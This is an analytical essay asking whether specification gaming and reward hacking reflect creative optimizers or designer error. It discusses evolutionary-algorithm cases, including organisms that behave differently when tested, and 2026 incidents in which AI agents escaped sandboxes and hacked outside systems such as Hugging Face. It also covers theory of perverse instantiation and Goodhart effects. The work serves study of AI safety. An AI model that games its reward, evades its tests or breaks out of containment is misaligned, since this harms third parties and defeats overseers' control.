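# Do Unintended Solutions Show Creative Optimizers or Only Designer Error?

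## What the episodes are and what is disputed

An unintended solution is a result that scores well on a measure of success in a way the designer did not mean to allow. Such results come from computer programs that search by trying many candidate answers, scoring each one and building on the best. Engineers use these programs to design lenses and robots, and AI companies use them to train their models. Researchers have found unintended solutions since at least the 1990s and still disagree about what they show.

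A small episode involving carbon atoms illustrates most of the disagreement. *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (Lehman, Clune and colleagues, 2020), a collection of 32 anecdotes, describes how William Punch of Michigan State University worked with physicists to look for a new low-energy structure of carbon, similar to the buckyball, a hollow cage of sixty atoms. Punch's team had an evolutionary algorithm, a program that scores a batch of candidates, discards the weak ones and fills the next batch with randomly altered copies of the rest. The scores came from the physicists' well-vetted model of the forces between carbon atoms, so structures with a lower calculated energy were copied more often.

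The search reached very low energies by putting every carbon atom at the same point in space, which real atoms cannot do. The irritated physicists asked, "Why did your genetic algorithm violate the laws of physics?" Punch's team replied, "Why did your physics model not catch that edge condition?" The physicists patched the model to stop atoms from coinciding, and the search ran again. It again produced very low energies, but the new structures broke a different physical law through another gap in the model. The physicists then ended the collaboration.

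Both questions are reasonable. The algorithm was minimizing a number, and the only physics available to it was what the model contained, so it violated no law it had been given. But the physicists were not obviously careless either. They had vetted their model, presumably on structures a physicist would think to try, and no physicist would think to try this one. Lehman and colleagues draw roughly this lesson, that experts have knowledge they never write into the score, and that some answers seem so ridiculous to them that they don't think to rule them out.

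### The basic terms

An optimizer is any process that searches for what scores highest on a given measure. Punch's evolutionary algorithm is one. Another is reinforcement learning, in which a program acts, receives a numerical reward, and shifts towards the actions that brought more reward. An AI agent, a model that carries out a task by taking actions on a computer, is also an optimizer when it tries one approach after another to pass a test.

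The specification is everything that determines what counts as success, including the score, the tests, the simulator, the instructions and the limits on what the optimizer can reach. In *Specification gaming*, an essay from the AI company DeepMind, Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues (2020) also use the term broadly, to cover the training environment as well as the reward. In the carbon case, the physicists were right to ask for low energy, but their simulator was faulty. On a narrow definition they still specified the task correctly, whereas on the broad one the simulator's fault was a fault in the specification. A flaw is the gap in the specification that an unintended solution uses.

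Specification gaming means meeting the letter of a specification while missing its purpose. Krakovna and colleagues describe a robot arm that was meant to stack a red Lego block on a blue one. The designers rewarded the arm according to the height of the red block's bottom face, and the arm flipped the block upside down instead of stacking it. They also compare specification gaming to a student copying someone else's homework because the mark depends only on the answers.

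Researchers usually call the behaviour reward hacking when the target is a reward or a grading signal, and they now use the term mostly for AI models in training and in tests. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016) was an early paper to use it. The paper lists reward hacking among the problems that come from having the wrong objective. It classes these problems as accidents, which it defines as unintended and harmful behaviour arising from poor design. That definition leans towards one side of the dispute because it places the cause with the designer.

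The words "gaming" and "hacking" can mislead here because they imply intent. An evolutionary algorithm has no concept of a rule, so it cannot bend one on purpose. Applied to such an algorithm, the words describe only how the result relates to the designer's purpose. Whether they describe anything more in a recent AI model has to be argued from evidence about that model.

### Three kinds of flaw

Sometimes the measure itself misses the goal. OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016), by Jack Clark and Dario Amodei, gives the standard example. It describes a reinforcement learning agent trained on CoastRunners, a video game in which most people take the aim to be finishing a boat race quickly. The game gives points for hitting targets along the route, but not directly for progress around the course. The OpenAI team assumed that the score would still reflect racing ability, and included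 the game in an internal benchmark of racing games. The agent instead found an isolated lagoon, where it turned in a large circle and knocked over the same three targets each time they reappeared. Although it caught fire, hit other boats and went the wrong way along the track, it scored 20 percent more on average than human players, and more than was possible by completing the course in the normal way.

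CoastRunners counted points exactly as its makers intended, and the mistake was in how OpenAI used the score. Clark and Amodei thought that a very small amount of human feedback might have been enough to stop the circling, which makes the flaw sound easy to fix. But they also wrote that it is often difficult or infeasible to capture exactly what one wants from an agent, which suggests that similar flaws will be hard to avoid.

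Other flaws are software bugs. In 1997 Robert Feldt, a software engineer at Chalmers University of Technology in Sweden, was using genetic programming, a form of evolutionary algorithm in which the candidates are computer programs, to produce controllers for a system that brakes landing aircraft. The aircraft hooks a cable attached to two drums of tape, and the program decides how hard to brake each drum. The requirements listed in *Generating diverse software versions with genetic programming* (Feldt, 1998) included stopping the aircraft within 335 metres and subjecting the pilot to no more than 2.8 g of deceleration. A simulator ran each landing and assigned penalties, so a perfect program would score zero.

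Feldt expected the search to take many generations. According to Lehman and colleagues, it produced nearly perfect programs almost at once, even for heavy bombers, and when he could find no bug in the evolutionary algorithm, he began to suspect the simulator. The programs were causing an overflow by calling for a force too large for the computer to store. The stored value rolled over to zero, so the simulator recorded a landing that put no strain on the aircraft, the cable or the pilot, although such a force would have been disastrous in reality.

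Feldt himself described a different mechanism in an earlier account, *An Interactive Software Development Workbench based on Biomimetic Algorithms* (2002). He wrote that the programs returned "not-a-number", a special value that computers use for the result of an undefined calculation, and that the simulator did not handle it properly. This version is probably more accurate, because Feldt's programs used floating-point numbers, which on ordinary computers become "infinity" when they grow too large and do not roll over to zero. In both accounts, the simulator accepted a value that no real brake could produce.

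Every program in the population was soon using the exploit, so something was visibly wrong, and Feldt easily spotted the fault once he traced a single simulated landing. He quickly fixed it, reviewed the simulator for similar faults and restarted the experiment. In his 1998 paper, he warns that the environment used for scoring must be free from errors because it is a single point of failure for everything the search produces. He may have known of this danger in advance or learned of it from the fault.

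A flaw can also be access that someone leaves open by mistake. In 2026, Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, disclosed four incidents in which AI agents in cybersecurity exercises broke into real outside systems. The agents had been told they could not reach the internet, but a misconfiguration had connected them to it.

These kinds overlap. Lehman and colleagues sort their cases into misspecified measures and bugs, among other headings, and they class the carbon atoms as a misspecified measure even though they trace the problem to edge cases in a simulator. Krakovna and colleagues doubt that the distinction is very deep. In their view, a simulator bug matters because the designer had assumed, without noticing, that the simulated physics was right. The designer of a traffic-routing system might likewise assume that the road network's software has no security holes. On this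 view, the lagoon, the braking fault and the open internet connection all result from an assumption that nobody examined.

The distinction still matters for the question of blame. Any programmer who looked at the right part of Feldt's simulator would have recognized the fault. The scoring in CoastRunners is wrong only when somebody uses it to measure racing, and a reviewer who read the game's code line by line would have found nothing to correct.

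### Three readings

One reading of these episodes is that the designer made an error. Somebody chose a bad measure, left a bug or forgot to close a connection, and a careful engineer would have caught it. Another is that the designer's foresight failed because a stronger search reaches more of what the designer never examined, so the care that was enough for a weak optimizer is no longer enough. A third is that both descriptions are true of the same event, since it requires both a flaw left by a person and a search that finds it.

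Krakovna and colleagues make points that support each of these views. They blame specification gaming on a misspecified task and explicitly not on the learning algorithm. But they add that correct specification can matter more as algorithms improve, because a slight misspecification may do no harm with a poor algorithm, while a very good one might exploit it to find an intricate solution far from what the designer meant. They also say that people who build learning algorithms should welcome the flipped Lego block as a sign of ability, but that it is a problem for someone who wants the blocks stacked.

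Labels do not settle much, because the same episode can easily be attributed to the designer or to the AI. OpenAI's title puts the fault in the reward function, while the entry for the same boat in the AI Incident Database, a public catalogue of AI failures, lists the main cause as "AI" and the intent as "Unintentional". The database's classification is not reliable, though, since it also lists the timing as "Post-deployment" when the boat never left a training experiment.

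### What divides them

Some of the disagreement is about whether the record is representative and accurate. Most of the older episodes are anecdotes, and Lehman and colleagues selected theirs from 90 that researchers sent in after an open call. For each one, there could be thousands of runs in which the search did what its designer wanted, or a dozen similar surprises that nobody wrote down. Without a base rate, the share of all runs that produce such surprises, it is hard to say whether they are rare or normal. Individual stories may also be inaccurate, and the case of Feldt's brakes is one reason to check them.

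Another question is what anyone could have foreseen. A flaw is foreseeable in kind if an engineer could have predicted the general type of trouble, and foreseeable in detail if the engineer could have predicted the particular gap and how a search would use it. The physicists could surely have guessed that their model would fail somewhere outside the range in which they had vetted it. Foreseeing that it would reward a heap of atoms at a single point would have taken a much more specific prediction, and after the patch they would have needed another. How much this counts against the designer-error reading depends on what it takes to prevent such flaws. If a general precaution would have been enough, a careful engineer needs only foresight in kind.

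Hindsight bias, the tendency to find an outcome more predictable once one knows it, makes it hard to judge afterward whether the experimenters' surprise was justified. Lehman and colleagues raise this problem and ask readers to allow the original experimenters some leeway. The request is fair, but they are defending their own surprise, and asking for leeway cannot show that it was justified.

The failing-foresight reading also implies that an optimizer made stronger by more trials, more training or a more capable model should exploit more flaws in the same specification. Anthropic reports that reducing reward hacking in training becomes harder as models advance, which fits this prediction. But the specification seldom stays the same. Stronger optimizers get harder tasks, and Krakovna and colleagues expect designers to make more false assumptions as tasks become too complex to think through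 in full. A rise in exploitation could therefore come from better searching, worse specifications, or a mixture of the two that would be hard to separate.

People can agree on every fact of a case and still disagree about whether to call it "creative". Lehman and colleagues adopt what they call the standard definition, on which a creative product is both original and effective. The stacked carbon atoms were original. They were effective by the energy model's measure but worthless to the physicists, so whether they meet the definition depends on whose measure counts. Krakovna and colleagues put the flipped Lego block on the same spectrum as Move 37, which the Go program AlphaGo played against the champion Lee Sedol. That move astonished human experts and proved pivotal in the game, but they say they have no objective way to tell the two sorts of solution apart. A stricter definition might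 also require some understanding of the rule that the solution gets around, and Punch's algorithm would not meet it, however original its results.

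## The case that they are ordinary design errors

The view that a machine's surprises come from its programmers is older than any of the episodes described so far. In *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation* (1960), the mathematician Norbert Wiener rejected the idea that a machine can produce only what people put into it. Arthur Samuel, an engineer at IBM, defended that idea in a reply published in *Science* in September 1960. He knew that programs could outdo the people who wrote them, since he had written one that learned to play checkers better than he did.

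"A machine is not a genie," Samuel wrote in a passage abridged in Today in Science History's *Arthur L. Samuel Quotes*. He argued that a machine has no will and that, unless it malfunctions, "nothing comes out which has not been put in". In his view, any intention the machine seems to have is either the programmer's own, "as specified in advance", or a subsidiary intention derived from it by rules the programmer also wrote.

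Samuel's idea of subsidiary intentions allows for surprises. Nobody intended the heap of carbon atoms in William Punch's project, but it followed from an energy model and a search procedure that people supplied. Samuel could have accepted that this result was new and still denied that the machine had any purpose of its own.

The weak point is the phrase "as specified in advance", because the programmers in these episodes specified one thing and wanted another. The physicists put the gap into their model, so Samuel would be right that it came from them, but they didn't know it was there. Reading the model's code might not have revealed it. Lehman and colleagues cite a well-known result in theoretical computer science that nobody can predict the outcome of many programs without running them. Samuel's principle is about where a result comes from, so it could be true of every recorded case and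 still leave open what the programmer could have known.

Samuel also thought that anyone who disagreed with him must believe either in magic or that human will is an illusion and people act mechanically, as machines do. The second option is less awkward than he supposed, because many people who think of brains as physical mechanisms would accept something close to it. They could add that his principle then applies to people too. A child's ideas come from genes, teachers and experience, yet some of them are still the child's own. Tracing a result back to its inputs is therefore not enough to show that the optimizer deserves no credit, although this doesn't mean that an evolutionary algorithm has intentions.

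Two decades later Samuel had not changed his mind. Samuel (1981) called Wiener's later fears "largely unjustified" in *The Future of Automatic Machinery*, a set of comments on a paper Wiener had written around 1952. Wiener had been close to Samuel's position in that paper, where he described the dangers of the machine as "a material embodiment of our own stupidities and shortcomings". Samuel added that Wiener did not foresee how far computers would develop, and could not have. So Samuel was willing to say that an expert had failed to foresee something about machines without being at fault.

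### The argument in 2025 and 2026

"AI as Normal Technology", an essay by the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, is the best-known recent statement of this outlook. They object that utopian and dystopian forecasts both tend to treat AI as "akin to a separate species", as quoted by Harvard's Berkman Klein Center (2025). They compare AI to electricity and say that calling it normal does not mean playing down its impact. On this view, a surprising result from an AI system calls for the same questions as an electrical fire, starting with who installed the equipment and how.

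Much of the sceptics' writing in 2026 responds to one event in July, when AI agents that OpenAI was testing on cybersecurity tasks escaped their sandbox, a closed computing environment meant to keep a program away from outside systems, and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Headlines said that the agents had gone "rogue". *The real danger in OpenAI’s Hugging Face hack* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) quotes a reply from Alan Woodward, a visiting professor of cybersecurity at the University of Surrey: "It was asked to do something, and it did it." *‘Going rogue’* (Ahmed, 2026) reports a similar view from Anil Seth, a neuroscientist at the University of Sussex, who said that the agents in Anthropic's case "were just doing exactly what human beings told them to do".

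The sceptics argue that every case contains an identifiable flaw, and that repairing the flaw ends the behaviour. They add that the optimizer has no notion of the intent it supposedly subverted, and that crediting the machine excuses the people who built and ran it.

In *The Hugging Face Incident Is Not an AI Story* (2026), security engineer Marius Horatau points out that OpenAI isolated the agents from one another but let all of them reach a shared service with network access, which he calls "just bad design". He writes that engineers have struggled with sandboxes for more than thirty years. They build modern ones, such as those in web browsers, on the assumption that something will eventually get through, so they put further barriers and monitoring behind the first. An engineer who follows that rule needs to foresee only the general kind of failure, not exactly how it will happen.

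Every unintended solution involves a flaw by definition, so being able to name one afterwards tells us little. Horatau's claim that OpenAI's gap broke a rule his profession already had is stronger, because it could have been false. A similar claim is much harder to make about the boat in CoastRunners. The closest existing rule is Goodhart's law, mentioned by Lehman and colleagues, the observation that a measure can become corrupted when people try hard to optimize it. But that law applies to every measure, so it would not have led a designer to expect the boat to circle in a lagoon.

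Horatau also writes that almost everything OpenAI presented as a feat of its models was "a joint property of the model and an environment it ran in". This concedes more than his title suggests, since a joint property also depends on the model. Joshua Saxe, who used to work on AI cybersecurity at Meta, told Stokel-Walker that testing of this kind was "totally normal" and had gone on for years, and that what had changed was the models' capability. Horatau could answer that a sandbox can be badly built even if nothing gets out of it. I think that is right, but it does not explain why the trouble came in 2026.

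It is hard to dispute that evolutionary algorithms have no notion of the designer's intent. Even Lehman and colleagues, who argue that evolution is creative, say that it lacks the foresight and intentionality of human creativity. Sceptics extend the point to AI models. In the Columbia Journalism Review's *AI Can’t Really ‘Go Rogue’*, Anika Collier Navaroli quotes Associated Press guidance that AI systems "do not think, feel, want, or understand". But this is advice to reporters about wording, and it cannot show how a particular model handles its instructions. Navaroli also likens the agents to a young relative who got onto a hotel's Wi-Fi by remembering how the password worked, which is an odd comparison for her purpose because children have intentions and understand rules.

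Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the AI safety organization Apollo Research, told Stokel-Walker that hacking another company was "definitely on the list of not okay" ways to complete OpenAI's task. Punch's algorithm had no way to take in such a list, but a language model receives instructions in ordinary English, and its developers also train it on what they want it to refuse. Some of their intent therefore reaches it, even if nobody knows quite what the model does with it. Woodward's remarks show the same difficulty. He said that the agent did what it was asked but also that its way out "was to cheat, basically", and both can be true only if this was specification gaming.

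Sceptics press hardest on the last step, about excuses. Ahmed reports that Kate Crawford, a professor at the University of Southern California, speaks of "accountability laundering", in which the designer, the deployer, the business customer and the user can each say that nobody yet knows who is responsible. In *Don't Let 'Misaligned' and 'Rogue' Agents Obscure Corporate Accountability*, Nguyen, Meyer and colleagues (2026) warn that investigators who start from the model's behaviour risk building the company's defence for it. Nguyen and colleagues would rather start from management's decisions and treat the break-in as a conventional failure of safeguards.

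This argument is about the effects of a description, and an accurate description can still have bad effects. The bad effects can also be avoided. Hobbhahn accepts the word "rogue" for behaviour so far from what OpenAI intended, but he still puts the duty on the company: "You have to be able to contain it." Seth similarly grants that OpenAI's agents did "unexpectedly bad things", while objecting to the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel's talk of secret AI civilizations (quoted in Marcus, 2026, *Dwarkesh Patels’s wildly popular but dangerously misleading account*).

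OpenAI's own account has moved in the direction that worries Nguyen and colleagues. In *The Hugging Face incident and other third-party impact from misaligned models*, OpenAI explains that it first understood the break-in mainly as a security issue and later as the work of models "resorting to misaligned strategies to solve hard tasks". Because OpenAI both trained the model and built the sandbox, the new description only moves the fault from one part of OpenAI's work to another, though it may sound like blaming the model.

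### The repair test

An experiment can check whether repairing the flaw ends the behaviour. The clearest example comes from GenProg, an evolutionary algorithm that fixes faulty software. A user gives it a buggy program and a set of tests, and it breeds altered copies of the program, favouring those that pass more tests. Lehman and colleagues report that MIT Lincoln Laboratory evaluated GenProg on a program that sometimes sorted numbers incorrectly. The tests checked whether the numbers in the output were in order. GenProg produced a program that always returned an empty list, which passed because it contained no numbers out of order.

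A list is in order if no number in it is larger than the one after it. An empty list meets this definition because it has no neighbouring numbers that could be the wrong way round. The tests therefore checked order correctly but didn't check that the numbers were still there. People write such tests with human programmers in mind, as Lehman and colleagues remark, and a human programmer fixing a sorting routine doesn't delete the numbers.

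The missing requirement is easy to state, but a hasty repair could still get it wrong. If the tester adds a rule that the output must be as long as the input, a program can pass by returning that many zeros. If the tester also requires every number in the output to occur in the input, a program can pass by repeating the smallest input number. The full requirement is that the output contains exactly the numbers in the input, each as many times as it occurs there, in sorted order. Only one output satisfies this for any given list. A program might still memorize the answers to the test lists, which the tester could prevent by drawing new lists at random.

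Sorting is an easy case for the sceptic because a complete definition of success exists and the tester merely failed to write it down. Two other GenProg episodes look similar. In one, the tests compared a program's output with correct answers stored in files. One candidate deleted the files, and the test then gave perfect scores to that candidate and all its peers. In the other, researchers limited how much processor time a program could use, and GenProg produced programs that slept forever, which uses no processor time. Lehman and colleagues say that in all cases changing the score or forbidding certain behaviour "eventually" led to properly repaired programs. They do not say how many attempts this took, but "eventually" suggests that one was not always enough.

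A successful repair shows that the behaviour depended on the flaw. But it also depended on the search, since a human programmer working from the same tests would probably never have submitted the empty list. The sceptic therefore needs another reason to call the flaw the real cause. A good practical reason is that the designer can remove the flaw and keep using the optimizer. Fire investigators blame faulty wiring rather than oxygen for much the same reason.

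Attempts to repair these errors have had mixed results. In an experiment by Ellefsen, Mouret and Clune, simulated creatures were supposed to learn which objects were safe to eat, but food and poison always alternated. The creatures evolved to eat every other item regardless of what it was, and putting the items in random order solved the problem. Peter Krcah had less success when he bred simulated creatures to jump. He first scored them by the greatest height of their centre of gravity, and some grew into tall towers. He then scored the height reached by whichever block had started lowest. This time evolution produced a long pole with a heavy head, which got nearly ten times the previous score without jumping, by toppling over and swinging its foot into the air.

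A sceptic can say that Krcah made two mistakes, but if every failed repair counts as another mistake, no result could count against the design-error view. To be worth testing, the view has to predict that only a few repairs will be needed and that a competent engineer will be able to find them. The carbon project can't test that prediction, because the physicists gave up after the second flaw and nobody knows how many more there were.

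### Ofria's organisms

The hardest case for the sceptics, which Lehman and colleagues also include, comes from Charles Ofria of Michigan State University. Ofria worked with digital organisms, small programs that copy themselves inside a computer, mutate and compete. Nobody gives them a score. Those that copy themselves faster leave more descendants, and in Ofria's system an organism could copy itself faster by performing certain tasks.

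Ofria wanted to study how organisms evolve to withstand a high mutation rate, but the gains from performing tasks interfered. He therefore tried to block every mutation that made an organism replicate faster. Whenever a mutation occurred, the system paused and checked how fast the new organism copied itself in a separate test environment, away from the others. It deleted any mutant that outpaced its parent.

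Replication rates stayed level for a time, as Ofria expected, and then began to rise. He discovered that he had been giving the organisms the same inputs in every test. They had evolved to stop replicating when they received those inputs, so the system did not eliminate them. In the main environment, they copied themselves faster than their parents had.

Ofria then gave the test environment the same random mix of inputs as the main one. This helped, but the rates kept rising because the organisms now randomly performed the useful tasks only some of the time. An organism that performed a task half the time had a 50 percent chance of passing the test, and it could still benefit from the task afterwards. No choice of inputs would have fixed this, because Ofria was judging a variable behaviour from a single trial. His third design, which worked, tracked replication rates along each line of descent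 and removed, in real time, any organism that would otherwise have out-replicated its ancestors.

Lehman and colleagues compare the organisms to animals playing dead in front of a predator, but the sceptic can explain the behaviour without deceit. Ofria's rule deleted mutants whose gains showed up in the test and spared those whose gains did not. After enough mutations, the survivors were bound to include organisms that were fast everywhere except in the test. Ofria had unintentionally bred them for this, and Samuel could fairly have said that Ofria put the behaviour in.

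Repair worked in the end, but Ofria found each flaw only after the organisms had exploited it. He knew the system well, and by the time of his first repair he also knew that organisms could evolve to evade his test. He took what Lehman and colleagues call "the logical step", but it left a different gap. He noticed the trouble because he was watching replication rates in the main environment. He would have seen no problem from the isolated test alone. A designer who relies on repair needs a warning sign like this, and also needs the flawed version to be harmless while it runs. Ofria lost time through his mistakes, whereas OpenAI could have learned its first clear lesson about its sandbox through harm to another company.

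### Responsibility and foresight

Sceptics often conflate the claim that the designer is responsible with the claim that the designer could have known. Nguyen and colleagues make both claims, writing that a model's outputs are "simply the result of processes and decisions made by humans" and that the events at OpenAI were "not unforeseeable". The first claim, if true, makes OpenAI answerable for what its agents did, but it doesn't show that anyone there could have predicted it, which requires separate evidence.

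An OpenAI team reportedly saw agents reaching the internet against the rules as early as 26 May. Monitoring tools raised alerts on 27 June and 5 July. OpenAI put partial fixes in place and resumed the tests on 7 July, and the intrusion into Hugging Face began on 10 July. The Stack cites a *Financial Times* report that OpenAI had been warned that its training approach could lead to a breakaway hacking incident. These warnings made more trouble of the same general type clearly foreseeable.

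The alerts are evidence about what OpenAI should have done after receiving them, since it could have stopped the tests without knowing what the agents would try next. They do not show that anyone could have described the agents' route before May. The July fixes may even resemble Ofria's first repair, in that people who knew about one gap closed it and left another. OpenAI may instead have left gaps open knowingly, which would reflect worse on the company and strengthen the sceptics' case.

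A designer can be responsible for a failure they could not have predicted. Porcaro (2026), in *Advanced AI Is Ultrahazardous. Let’s Treat It That Way*, argues that advanced AI poses some risk to digital infrastructure that nobody can fully remove, and asks who should pay when models cause harm. His answer draws on the American law of ultrahazardous activities, under which a company that blasts rock generally has to pay for the damage even if it took every reasonable precaution. The victim does not have to prove that the company could have predicted how the particular blast would go wrong. The doctrine still involves foresight of the general kind of danger, because it covers activities that people know to be dangerous no matter how much care they take.

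Under a rule like Porcaro's, a sceptic could concede that nobody would have predicted the route the agents found and still hold OpenAI liable. In ordinary negligence law, however, a court asks what a reasonable company would have foreseen and done about it, so a company that can present its accident as novel and unanticipated has the start of a defence. Nguyen and colleagues therefore have good reason to insist that OpenAI could have known, as well as that it was responsible.

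## The case that foresight fails as optimizers get stronger

Norbert Wiener, whose 1960 article provoked Samuel's reply, allowed that people might be able to understand any machine they built "sooner or later". He worried that a machine could finish its task before anyone had worked out what it was doing, and that criticism would then come too late to be useful. The line under his title warned that learning machines "may develop unforeseen strategies at rates that baffle their programmers".

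Wiener's evidence was that checkers programs like Samuel's outplayed their programmers after 10 to 20 hours of training. Winning at checkers is what the programmers intended, but Wiener also imagined a program that learns from a war game how to fight a push-button war. If the rules for winning the game differ from what the country wants, the same skill that finds a brilliant checkers move might find a policy that wins on points but sacrifices the country's survival.

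He also described a bottle factory run by a machine for maximum output. The owner goes bankrupt before learning that production should have stopped six months earlier. This example depends on slow supervision, which explains little about the older recorded cases. William Punch and Robert Feldt lost little by finding out late, and more time beforehand would probably not have helped them, because they had not thought to look in the right place.

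### Options nobody considered

Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the first people to work on the risks of advanced AI, described this gap more precisely on Arbital, a website of technical explanations. In Arbital's *Unforeseen maximum*, a programmer chooses a score, U, that she hopes will promote her real aim, V. Of the options she can think of, the one with the highest U is also good by V, so she concludes that a machine that maximizes U will do good. That conclusion can be wrong even though she was right about every option she considered, because the machine searches a larger set, which may contain an option with an even higher U and a very low V.

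The example comes from a 2009 talk in which the AI researcher Jürgen Schmidhuber proposed that an AI should maximize its gain in compressing sensory data, meaning its progress in finding shorter descriptions of what it observes. He expected this goal to lead to science and art. Yudkowsky replied from the audience that the AI would gain more compression by building a device that encrypts long, regular streams of 1s and 0s and then reveals the key. The data would look random until the key arrived, and would then compress to almost nothing.

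Yudkowsky argues that people look for options they would like, so they overlook strange, worthless ones that score well. That fits the physicists in Punch's project. But the Schmidhuber story also counts against the view it is meant to support, because Yudkowsky foresaw the flaw in detail during a question-and-answer session by searching for high scores instead of good outcomes.

The argument so far is about oversight and would apply to an optimizer of any strength. Arbital connects it to strength by adding that an AI may have fewer options during development than it has later. The programmer has watched the system behave well, so she has good reason to be confident. When the system becomes more capable, the bad option becomes available to it, although the score has not changed.

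The philosopher Nick Bostrom gave the problem its best-known name, perverse instantiation, in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*. It occurs when an AI satisfies the criteria of its goal in a way that violates the intentions of the people who set the goal. An AI whose goal is to make people smile might paralyse their faces into permanent grins. If the programmers forbid it to interfere with facial muscles, it might stimulate the part of the brain that controls those muscles.

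Arbital's *Nearest unblocked strategy* follows such repairs through many rounds. In its example, an AI with the goal of making people happy starts by telling jokes and taking out the garbage. As it becomes more capable, it plans to give people heroin. The programmers add a penalty for that, and it turns to cocaine, then to inventing a drug that is not on their list, then to paying humans to administer heroin, then to an advertising campaign for heroin. Each penalty removes one option, and the next best is usually very similar. Between rounds, the AI goes back to taking out the garbage and everything seems fine. Peter Krcah's simulated creatures went through one such round when he changed how they were scored and they switched from growing tall to toppling over.

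Yudkowsky states three conditions for the argument. The search must turn to a similar option when one is blocked. The domain must be too rich for anyone to list all the relevant options, which rules out tic-tac-toe. And the designer must be unable to say exactly what success is. Chess is complicated, but it fails this last condition because its rules define checkmate, so a stronger chess program simply wins more often.

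DeepMind's 2020 essay applies a similar idea to simulators. Krakovna and colleagues describe a simulated robot that was supposed to walk but hooked its legs together and slid along the ground. They write that the underlying problem "isn't the bug itself but a failure of abstraction". An abstraction here is a simplified picture that leaves out whatever seems not to matter, and every design relies on one. Fixing the bug corrects the picture in one place but doesn't show the designer where else it may be wrong.

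They extend the point to the specification itself. Designers usually assume that an agent cannot alter the measure of its own success. But a reward function is stored on a computer, and human preferences are in people's heads, so an agent that acts in the real world might be able to alter either.

Any flaw can be described as a failure of abstraction, so the phrase is useful only if it leads to a prediction, in this case that a wider search will expose more such failures. Arbital calls the nearest unblocked strategy a "foreseeable" difficulty, so holders of this view agree with the sceptics that an engineer can foresee this kind of problem, but they deny that this tells her what to fix.

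### How often a search finds a rare flaw

If each trial independently has probability p of triggering a flaw, then N trials all miss it with probability (1 − p)^N, and at least one finds it with probability 1 − (1 − p)^N. When p is 1 in 10,000, a designer who runs 100 checks has about a 1 percent chance of seeing the flaw. An optimizer that runs 10,000 trials has a 63 percent chance of finding it, and one that runs 100,000 has a chance above 99.99 percent.

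The optimizer in this example is no cleverer than the designer, but it tries more things. A hundred clean checks also don't rule out a flaw, since one that appears in 3 percent of trials would escape all of them about one time in twenty. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) uses a more general form of this calculation for language models in use. It finds the chance that at least one of n queries reaches some level of risk by multiplying together the chances that each stays below it and subtracting the result from one.

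One important difference between this model and real searches is that the designer and the optimizer rarely sample from the same pool. If the physicists tested their carbon model only on plausible structures, a million more such tests would not have found the flaw.

Optimizers also build on partial success. If a weak version of an exploit scores slightly better than honest work, the search moves towards it, and p rises as it goes. If the exploit earns nothing until it is complete, the search gets no guidance. Optimizers keep what they find, too. A one-in-100,000 result would hardly matter if the optimizer discarded it, but Feldt's evolutionary algorithm copied it until every program in the population used it.

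### Picking the winner on a noisy score

Many scores are slightly wrong everywhere rather than wrong because of a single bug. To see the effect of search on such scores, suppose each candidate's score is the sum of its true value and an error. The two are independent, and each follows a standard normal distribution, a bell curve with an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. The optimizer picks the candidate with the highest score.

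If each candidate's score is the sum of its value and an independent error, both drawn from a standard normal distribution, the scores have a standard deviation of about 1.41. The best of 10 draws from a normal distribution is on average about 1.54 standard deviations above the mean, and the best of 1,000 is about 3.24 above it. The winning score therefore averages about 2.2 with 10 candidates and 4.6 with 1,000. Value and error contribute equally to that average, so the winner's expected error rises from about 1.1 to 2.3.

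So the winner's score overstates its true value by more as the search grows, but the true value also rises, from 1.1 to 2.3. If the error has three times the spread of the true value, the winner's error goes from about 4.4 to 9.2 while its true value goes from about 0.5 to 1.0. That is a small gain for a hundred times as much search, but it is still a gain. Error alone does not make search harmful, so showing that larger searches exaggerate the winner's score more is not enough to show harm.

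*Best-of-N Test-Time Steering Can Lead to Reward Hacking in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) reports this exaggeration in models that control robots. The more candidate actions the system chose from, the more it favoured ones whose predicted scores were too high. Choosing at random among several high-scoring actions, so that a single inflated score could not determine the choice, helped only modestly.

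The harmless result depends on how quickly large errors become rare. If value and error are both normally distributed, a candidate that scores 10 is billions of times likelier to have a value of 5 and an error of 5 than an average value of 0 and an error of 10, because a normal distribution makes one extreme number far rarer than two moderate ones. If value stays normal but the likelihood of an error falls only with the cube of its size, the second combination becomes more than 30,000 times likelier than the first. A very high score then indicates a huge error and gives almost no information about value.

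*Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) proves that selecting for ever higher scores can bring the expected true value back to the average of all candidates. This happens when the error in the score is heavy-tailed and some further conditions hold, including that error and value are independent and that value has a much lighter tail. An error is heavy-tailed if the chance of it exceeding a given size shrinks more slowly than any exponential curve. The paper calls this result catastrophic Goodhart, although the outcome is no worse than choosing at random. If the error's tail is light enough and value has no upper limit, expected value instead grows without limit.

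Kwa and colleagues mainly study reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which developers train a language model to score highly on a reward model, a second model trained to predict human judgements. Developers usually add a penalty for drifting from the language model's original behaviour, hoping to limit the damage from the reward model's mistakes. Kwa and colleagues show that this can fail when rewards are heavy-tailed. A model could produce outputs with enormous scores so rarely that the measured drift is close to zero, and still have an arbitrarily high average reward without being any more useful than before.

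Kwa and colleagues then checked whether real reward models have heavy tails. They used two open reward models to score 30,000 random strings of text and 16,000 strings written by a language model. Most of the score distributions looked roughly normal, one was ambiguous, and a targeted search for high-scoring strings found nothing extreme enough to produce the catastrophe. This is evidence against the catastrophe for those reward models, though Kwa and colleagues note that they could search only a tiny part of the possible strings. Errors from a software fault seem more likely to have a heavy tail, since a fault can produce a number unrelated to the usual range of scores.

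Capping the score, which Kwa and colleagues mention as a way to prevent the catastrophe, doesn't deal with every flaw either. GenProg's empty list got no more than full marks, so a cap at full marks would not have prevented it.

### When the error depends on the candidate

Light-tailed error doesn't guarantee continued improvement if the error depends on the true value, and Kwa and colleagues doubt that the two are independent in practice. In their counterexample, the score is exact for very good and very bad candidates but noisy for middling ones, whose true values lie between −1 and 1. The noise is normally distributed with mean zero. An extremely high score still almost always belongs to a middling candidate with a lucky error, because candidates that deserve such a score are much rarer. Kwa and colleagues give the limit of expected true value as 0. It should be 1, because candidates near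 the top of the noisy range need slightly less luck to reach a given score, and at extreme scores this small difference is enough to make them dominate. Their point still holds, since expected true value levels off at 1 however long the search continues.

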